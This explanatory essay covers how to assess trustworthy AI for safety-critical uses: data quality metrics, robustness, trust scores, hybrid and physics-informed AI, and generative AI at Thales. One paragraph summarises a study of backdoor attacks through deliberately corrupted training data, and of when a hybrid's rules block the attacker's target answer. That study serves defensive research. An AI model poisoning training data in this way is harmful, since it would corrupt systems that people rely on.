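N is the number of items, and γ(dᵢ) is 0 if item dᵢ is missing and 1 otherwise. A file with 1,000 entries, 50 of them blank, scores 0.95. The formula only counts missing items that the team planned to collect, so a dataset with no images taken at dusk can still score 1.

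Timeliness depends on how old a value is:

timeliness = max(1 − age / shelf life, 0)ˢ

The shelf life is the longest time that such values stay up to date, and the exponent s controls how strongly age affects the score. Experts estimate both. Data 30 days old with a shelf life of 120 days score 0.75 if s is 1 and 0.56 if s is 2. After 120 days they score 0.

Correctness compares a recorded value ω with the real value ωₘ, using a distance d that suits the subject:

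correctness = 1 / (1 + d(ω, ωₘ))

If a label puts a cable at 42 metres when it is really at 40, the distance is 2 and the score is 0.33. In kilometres, the same error gives a distance of 0.002 and a score of 0.998. The team therefore has to decide how large an error matters before it can interpret the score. It also needs the real value, which can be expensive to check.

A data set can score well on all three formulas and still contain the wrong mix of images. Awadid and colleagues therefore add two attributes, diversity and representativeness. Diversity is whether the data include all the required conditions, and representativeness is whether their proportions match those the system meets in use, which engineers can check with statistical tests such as chi-square. The two can conflict. If 1% of the drone's encounters involve wet cables, a representative set of 10,000 images has only 100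 that show them. That may be too few for training and is certainly too few for a demanding test. Even if the detector found all 100, engineers could only conclude from the 3/n rule that it misses fewer than about 3% of wet cables.

The 2023 paper took its data quality characteristics from ISO/IEC 25012, a general standard from 2008. It also mentioned ISO/IEC 5259, a series on data quality for machine learning whose parts on terminology and measures were then drafts. ISO and IEC published both parts in 2024, along with parts on management and processes, and added one on governance in 2025. Teams can now take measures from a finished standard, but they still have to set thresholds that suit their own project's risks.

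### Robustness and explainability

A model M is locally robust at an input x if no small change to x alters the output:

for every x′, d(x, x′) ≤ δ ⇒ M(x) = M(x′)

Here d is the distance between two inputs, δ is the largest change considered, and the arrow means "implies". For the drone, x might be an image of a cable and x′ the same image with slightly brighter pixels.

This definition requires the output to be consistent, but not necessarily correct. A detector that reports "no obstacle" for every image is locally robust at every input. In 2022, Mattioli and colleagues used "robustness" in a stronger sense, to mean the ability to give correct answers in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, and concluded that an inaccurate system cannot be robust. Anyone reading a robustness score needs to know which sense the engineers meant.

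Global robustness extends the requirement to all inputs, and the outputs for x and x′ must stay within a small distance ε of each other. Mattioli and colleagues acknowledge that this may be infeasible to verify. Engineers usually test a sample of disturbances instead. The organisers of the weld contest blurred images, changed their brightness, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 20 pixels, then calculated how performance changed as the disturbance grew. They set the limit for blur by eye, at the point where the weld was no longer visible.

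Explainability is harder to score because it covers several properties that don't improve together. Awadid and colleagues include interpretability (how easily a person can understand the system), fidelity (how closely an explanation matches the model's behaviour) and usefulness (how well the explanation supports a decision). The fidelity error is the average of (g(x′) − f(x′))² over inputs x′ near x, where f is the model and g is a simpler model that explains f near x. The assessor has to ask users about usefulness because there is no such formula for it.

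A three-rule explanation of the drone's detector might be easy to read but wrong about half the images, while an accurate one might need thousands of rules. Averaging readability and accuracy into a single score could rate the two equally, although neither would satisfy both a pilot and an auditor. In 2022, Mattioli and her co-authors considered human evaluation the most reliable method so far. Automatic measures, such as the depth of a decision tree, are more objective and easier to apply at scale, but they measure human understanding only indirectly.

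### Objections to a trust score

A single score can hide a dangerous weakness. An entry in the weld contest could score 80 out of 100 even if it failed completely at detecting unusable images, provided it was perfect at everything else. In a factory, such a system might approve welds that its camera could not capture clearly. The Choquet integral and the minimum can penalise this imbalance, and the tree keeps the separate scores available. Mattioli and colleagues also discuss radar charts, which plot every attribute but don't show how the attributes interact. It would probably be safer to set a minimum score for each attribute identified as critical in the hazard analysis, and to use the overall score only to compare systems that meet all of these minimums.

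The weights are also subjective, which the authors accept because u represents stakeholders' preferences. They ask for rigorous procedures to manage the subjectivity, and add that experienced AI and safety engineers may know enough to set suitable thresholds even when an attribute is vague. That is reasonable within one engineering team, but stakeholders can have opposing interests. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a vendor that offers airports two equally accurate face-recognition systems and charges far more for the faster one, which scores higher on the vendor's own index of "operational adequacy". The authorities see no benefit in the extra speed because passengers are queuing anyway. A better formula would not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what deserves weight.

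The organisers of the weld contest refined their scoring weights after a warm-up round by checking how reference solutions would score. This is sensible in a contest, but a manufacturer seeking certification could use the same freedom to adjust the weights until its product passed. The certification authority would therefore have to agree to the weights before seeing the results.

A more philosophical objection, reported in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025), is that trusting a machine is a category mistake. On this view, people can only rely on a car, because it cannot betray them by breaking down the way a friend can by breaking a promise. Mattioli and her co-authors partly avoid this objection by separating trust, which includes a person's subjective opinion, from trustworthiness, which they treat as an objective matter of evidence. Ferrario answers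 it more fully by considering an AI system trustworthy if it upholds documented commitments about how it will work, such as a level of accuracy, which need not be moral commitments. He also combines these commitments into one overall level, so his account supports aggregation too. Speaking of evidence for reliance instead of trust would not change the engineering.

Paaßen and colleagues raise another objection that is harder to answer, which is that people can have good reason to distrust a system that meets every requirement on a list. In their example, a health insurer uses a certified system to predict illness and raise premiums. Customers have reason to be suspicious because the insurer gains from overestimating their risk, even if it never does so. The ethics branch of the Confiance.ai tree includes fairness and accountability, but a good score for the software does not show whether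 the insurer should be using it. Paaßen and colleagues also consider it healthy to trust a system with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it with others. An engineer who defines an ODD and monitors for departures from it already does something similar.

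## The case for hybrid AI

The drone's detector is hard to certify partly because the network has to learn everything from images, including things engineers already know. In their Thales position paper, Mattioli and Meyer propose putting that knowledge into the system. They argue that machine learning (ML) is good at perception, but it is opaque, often fragile, and needs a lot of data and energy. Symbolic AI reasons from knowledge that an engineer can read and correct, but it can fail when its inputs are uncertain. Combining the two should make the system more robust and easier to interpret, and therefore easier to validate for certification.

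A thin cable may be invisible to the drone against a grey sky, and a network trained only to spot cables will then miss it. The pylons on either side are easy to see, so a hybrid system could use a network to find them, then infer the cable from a written rule that cables normally run between neighbouring pylons. An auditor can read that rule, and nobody has to collect thousands of images of nearly invisible cables.

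Mattioli came to this argument after years of running laboratories on symbolic and hybrid AI. Before the position paper, Mattioli, Pedroza and colleagues (2022) wrote about hybrid AI for safety-critical systems in *Combining Data-Driven and Knowledge-Based AI Paradigms*.

Thales also favours hybrid AI. Computer Weekly's *Thales* reports that Marko Erman, the company's chief scientist, told a briefing in Singapore that data alone can mislead. Ice cream sales rise and fall with shark bites, for example, because both depend on warm weather. He argued that adding physics, rules and logic supplies causes as well as correlations. Aviation Week's *Thales Bets On Hybrid AI For Future Automation* reports that the company is developing hybrid AI for air traffic management and large drones, as steps towards commercial aircraft. Thales stands to benefit if this approach succeeds, since it has decades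 of knowledge about sensors and simulation that a pure software company would lack.

### How a physics-informed network works

The position paper's most developed example is the physics-informed neural network. An ordinary network learns by reducing the gap between its outputs and the measurements. A physics-informed one also pays a penalty for breaking a known equation. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a work on validating AI in physics, gives the general form, which with a squared penalty is:

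total loss = data error + λ × squared physics error

The number λ sets how much the equation counts relative to the measurements.

Take a cup of coffee cooling in a room. Newton's law of cooling relates its temperature T to the room temperature Tₐ:

dT/dt = −k(T − Tₐ)

With k at 0.1 per minute, the coffee at 80 degrees and the room at 20, the law gives a rate of −0.1 × 60 = −6 degrees per minute. The network outputs a temperature for each moment, and the training software differentiates that output to find the network's rate. If that rate is −5, the physics error is 1 and the penalty adds λ × 1 to the loss.

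The software can apply the penalty at times when nobody took a measurement. Suppose the coffee starts at 80 degrees and the readings stop after ten minutes. An ordinary network could predict almost anything for minute 30, but the penalty pushes the physics-informed one towards the 23 degrees that the law implies. Such networks can therefore do well with little data, although *VERaiPHY* recommends always validating predictions outside the training data.

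Mattioli and Meyer write that the equations limit the solutions open to the network. That is too strong for a penalty, which encourages compliance and does not guarantee it. Suppose a faulty thermometer indicates a rate of −5, and the data error is also a squared error in the rate r. Training then minimises (r + 5)² + λ(r + 6)², and the best value is:

r = −(5 + 6λ) / (1 + λ)

This gives −5.5 when λ is 1 and −5.9 when λ is 9. It never reaches −6, however large λ is. The software also averages the penalty over a finite set of points, so a serious violation at one moment may barely affect the total. If somebody blows on the coffee, k changes, and a large λ keeps the network close to a law that is now wrong.

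Engineers can instead build the physics into the network's structure as a hard constraint. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) compares such a network with an ordinary physics-informed one. The hard-constrained network's error was several orders of magnitude lower on a robot arm, but it did worse on a mass-spring system and a standard predator-prey model.

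The position paper also mentions networks trained with methods from information geometry, which account for the geometric structure of a network's parameters. Early trials used them to recognise targets from radar signatures and to analyse images from fisheye cameras. On the symbolic side, it cites a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA launched in 2022 to combine learning with symbolic reasoning.

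### Engineering symbolic and hybrid systems

The lifecycle paper that Thales published in January 2026 extends the W-shaped process beyond ML and divides symbolic AI into two groups. Simple techniques, such as rule-based decisions and expert systems for predictive maintenance, already run in certified products, and existing standards suit them. Advanced reasoning engines, layered ontologies and adaptive planners are harder to predict from their individual rules, so the paper proposes using the new process for them. It gives examples of both groups but no test for telling them apart, which developers would need because the group determines what evidence they must produce.

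For the complex group, knowledge replaces training data. Engineers turn the system requirements into detailed scenarios, organise what experts know into a knowledge base, choose a reasoning algorithm and write the inference rules. They then verify the result with simulations and formal methods, including model checking, which searches a system's possible states for any that break a requirement. For the drone, model checking could show that the rules never command full speed towards a reported cable, but not that the camera would report the cable in the first place.

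Designers of a hybrid system must also decide where its parts meet. For instance, equations might shape the network's training, or an ontology might interpret its output. Engineers verify each part by its own methods, then test the interfaces and put the whole system through simulations and stress tests. The authors admit that testing how the parts interact will require "innovative strategies", and they do not yet have a worked-out method.

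This gap is serious because a system can fail even when each part passes its tests. Suppose that in low sun the drone's network sometimes mistakes a row of lamp posts for pylons, but rarely enough to meet its requirement. The rule about cables is also correct, but when it is applied to these false pylons, the system infers cables that aren't there and the drone stops in mid-air. Testers would have to find the specific network errors that the rules make worse, and an average error rate doesn't help them do that.

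### One name for many designs

The position paper defines hybrid AI very broadly. Its definition includes reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, when the training takes place in a simulator. It also includes language models that look up documents or work with software agents. Neither has much in common with the rule about pylons. A controller trained in a simulator can be as opaque as any other network, and the position paper warns that its quality depends on how closely the simulation matches reality.

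"Hybrid AI is more trustworthy" is therefore too broad a claim for one experiment to test. Even hybrids with similar designs can behave differently. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compares two hybrids on four image datasets after adding 3% noise. The hybrid whose network had trained on the specialised data lost more accuracy than the one that paired a general-purpose model with symbolic programs.

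At the Singapore briefing, Thales executives said a radar classifier had improved drone identification by 35% and cut false alarms by 70%. Computer Weekly gives no baseline or test conditions, so the figures don't show whether the improvement came from the physics, better data or a newer network.

### Experiments on robustness

Controlled comparisons are more useful, and several appeared in 2025 and 2026. In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025) tested five open language models on 81 logic problems and on altered problems from Wu and colleagues (2024), who had swapped key nouns for implausible ones without changing the logic. In the hybrid version, the model only translated each problem into formal logic, and a theorem prover solved it. The hybrid's accuracy changed by less than five points with every model. When a Mistral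 model answered directly, its accuracy fell from 85% to 44%.

But the hybrid was usually less accurate. Qwen2.5 32B, the largest model tested, solved 89% of the original problems and 90% of the altered ones when it reasoned step by step in ordinary language, but only 70% and 74% with the prover. A prover can only work from the translation it receives, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that the models struggled to translate convoluted sentences. For this model at least, reasoning in ordinary language was also about as stable as using the prover.

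*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) compared a network and a hybrid more closely by giving both the same image encoder, data and training procedure. The hybrid resisted deliberately corrupted training data better on average, but the protection depended on whether its rules excluded the wrong answer. When the task was to multiply two single digits, the hybrid never answered 13, because no two single digits multiply to 13. It had no comparable protection against answering 0, which is a possible product.

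Robots provide more practical evidence. In *NS-VLA*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a symbolic plan of stages to a learned robot controller. Success rose from 71.2% to 76.5% on a standard benchmark, from 45.4% to 51.8% on a held-out one, and from 40% to 60% on a real robot. Both versions still lost about 25 points between the standard benchmark and the held-out one, so the plan made the robot better at its tasks without making it much less sensitive to change.

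*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest difference, based on tests of agents on household tasks in two simulators. The hybrid agent uses a vision-language model to find the relevant objects. A formal model of the actions then blocks any step whose conditions are not met, such as putting a cup into a closed microwave, and a search chooses among the valid plans.

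| System | VirtualHome (200 tasks) | ALFWorld (134 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, 4 billion parameters | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| Direct learned policy, 27 billion parameters | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, direct | 91.0% | 50.8% |

The hybrid had several advantages, so its results cannot be credited to the formal model alone. With the 27-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, blocking invalid actions alone achieved 32.3%, search alone achieved 29.2%, and the two together achieved 95.5%. Most of the remaining failures came from perception. For example, a fork that blended into a tabletop never entered the formal description of the room, so even correct planning could not find it. The drone's rule about pylons would fail in the same way if the camera missed the pylons.

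The evidence for physics-informed networks depends heavily on what they are compared with. *Overcoming the Limits of Finite Difference Method* (2026) describes earlier work by Wong and colleagues on fluid flow, in which a physics-informed network trained on data with as much noise as signal performed about as well as an ordinary network trained on data with a tenth of the noise. Jekic, Natsaridou and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the robustness of Physics-Informed Neural Networks to noise for Inverse Problems*, compared physics-informed networks with the finite-element method, a conventional way of solving equations numerically. On a noisy two-dimensional flow, the conventional method had an error of 0.0013 and the best network had an error of 0.01. An engineer who already has the right equation should probably try the conventional solver first.

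### Are hybrids easier to verify?

The robot planner supports this part of Mattioli and Meyer's case. Every plan it produces is valid by construction, provided the formal model of the actions is correct and the vision-language model has identified the right objects. An ordinary learned policy has no such guarantee. Engineers still have to show that both conditions hold, but this task is better defined than showing that a whole network behaves well.

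Other hybrids are harder to verify. In a probabilistic one, a network gives each symbol a probability, and the reasoning part adds up the results over every possible combination. One driving task that Corallo and colleagues used has 21 yes-or-no symbols, which makes about two million combinations. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) proved that verifying the robustness of such systems exactly is extremely hard in the worst case (NP^#P-hard). But they also developed an approximate method and used it to verify a safety property on real driving data.

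Readable rules can also give false confidence. Corallo and colleagues discuss "reasoning shortcuts", in which a system satisfies its rules while assigning the wrong meanings to the symbols in them. If a car's rule is to stop for a red light or a pedestrian, a network that confuses the two will still stop every time, but its explanation will be wrong. The mistake becomes dangerous when engineers add a rule that treats pedestrians differently from lights.

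The symbolic part therefore helps most when it can block a dangerous output and somebody has separately checked the symbols it receives. This case for hybrid AI is narrower than the position paper's, but easier to defend to an auditor.

### Complex problems and formal proof

One of the paper's premises is out of date. Mattioli and Meyer wrote that learned systems suit perception but are less effective at solving complex problems. But in the logic test by Bansal and colleagues, a fairly small language model did better when it reasoned in ordinary language than when it used a theorem prover. Researchers now give AI agents much harder work, and *TheoPhysEval* (2026) assesses how well they solve theoretical physics problems on their own. A general weakness at reasoning is no longer a good reason to add a symbolic component.

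The need for evidence remains. By the 3/n rule used for the drone's test flights, a perfect score on 81 representative problems would only show that the failure rate is probably below about 4%, whereas the drone's camera was allowed one miss in a thousand. A physicist can also check a calculation before relying on it, but a drone has to act on its detector's output within a second or two.

Mathematicians can use a powerful model without trusting it. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. This combines learning with symbolic verification. The model can stay a black box because the assurance comes from the checker, which is a much simpler program. Engineers could prove properties of the drone's control software the same way. They would still have to validate the formal statement,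 since a correct proof of the wrong requirement is useless. They also couldn't use this method to prove that the drone recognizes cables correctly, because nobody can write a formal statement of what a cable looks like in pixels.

### Generative AI

Thales also wants to use generative AI in critical systems, but the position paper identifies two main difficulties. The model may need confidential operational data, and somebody has to verify what it generates. The proposed design places a language model between two "grounding" steps. The first adds relevant operational data to the user's request, and the second processes the model's response before any command reaches Thales's applications.

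Two techniques support this. Retrieval-augmented generation finds relevant documents and supplies them to the model with the question. ReACT (reasoning and acting) has the model write out its reasoning and possibly act on it. Retrieval gives the model better information but does not stop it from misinterpreting a document. The written reasoning also needs care. Mattioli and Meyer describe how an early version of ChatGPT, asked whether an elephant egg or a whale egg was heavier, chose the elephant's and gave a well-structured explanation. They use the example to distinguish persuasive AI from explainable AI, and reasoning that a model writes for its users could be either.

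At the time of the paper, Thales was running more than a hundred experiments with generative AI. Some were for office work such as summarising documents, and others were closer to critical systems. The company also hoped to generate realistic radar data and target trajectories for unusual situations, which could fill gaps in a training set if engineers checked them against real measurements. One project, GenAI4SOC, generates rules for detecting cyberattacks. An analyst can read each rule and test it on past network traffic before using it, so the learned model itself does not need to be trustworthy. GenAI4MCS, a more ambitious project, aims to build autonomous, adaptive assistants for military command and control. Its users may have to act on a recommendation before anyone has time to check it.
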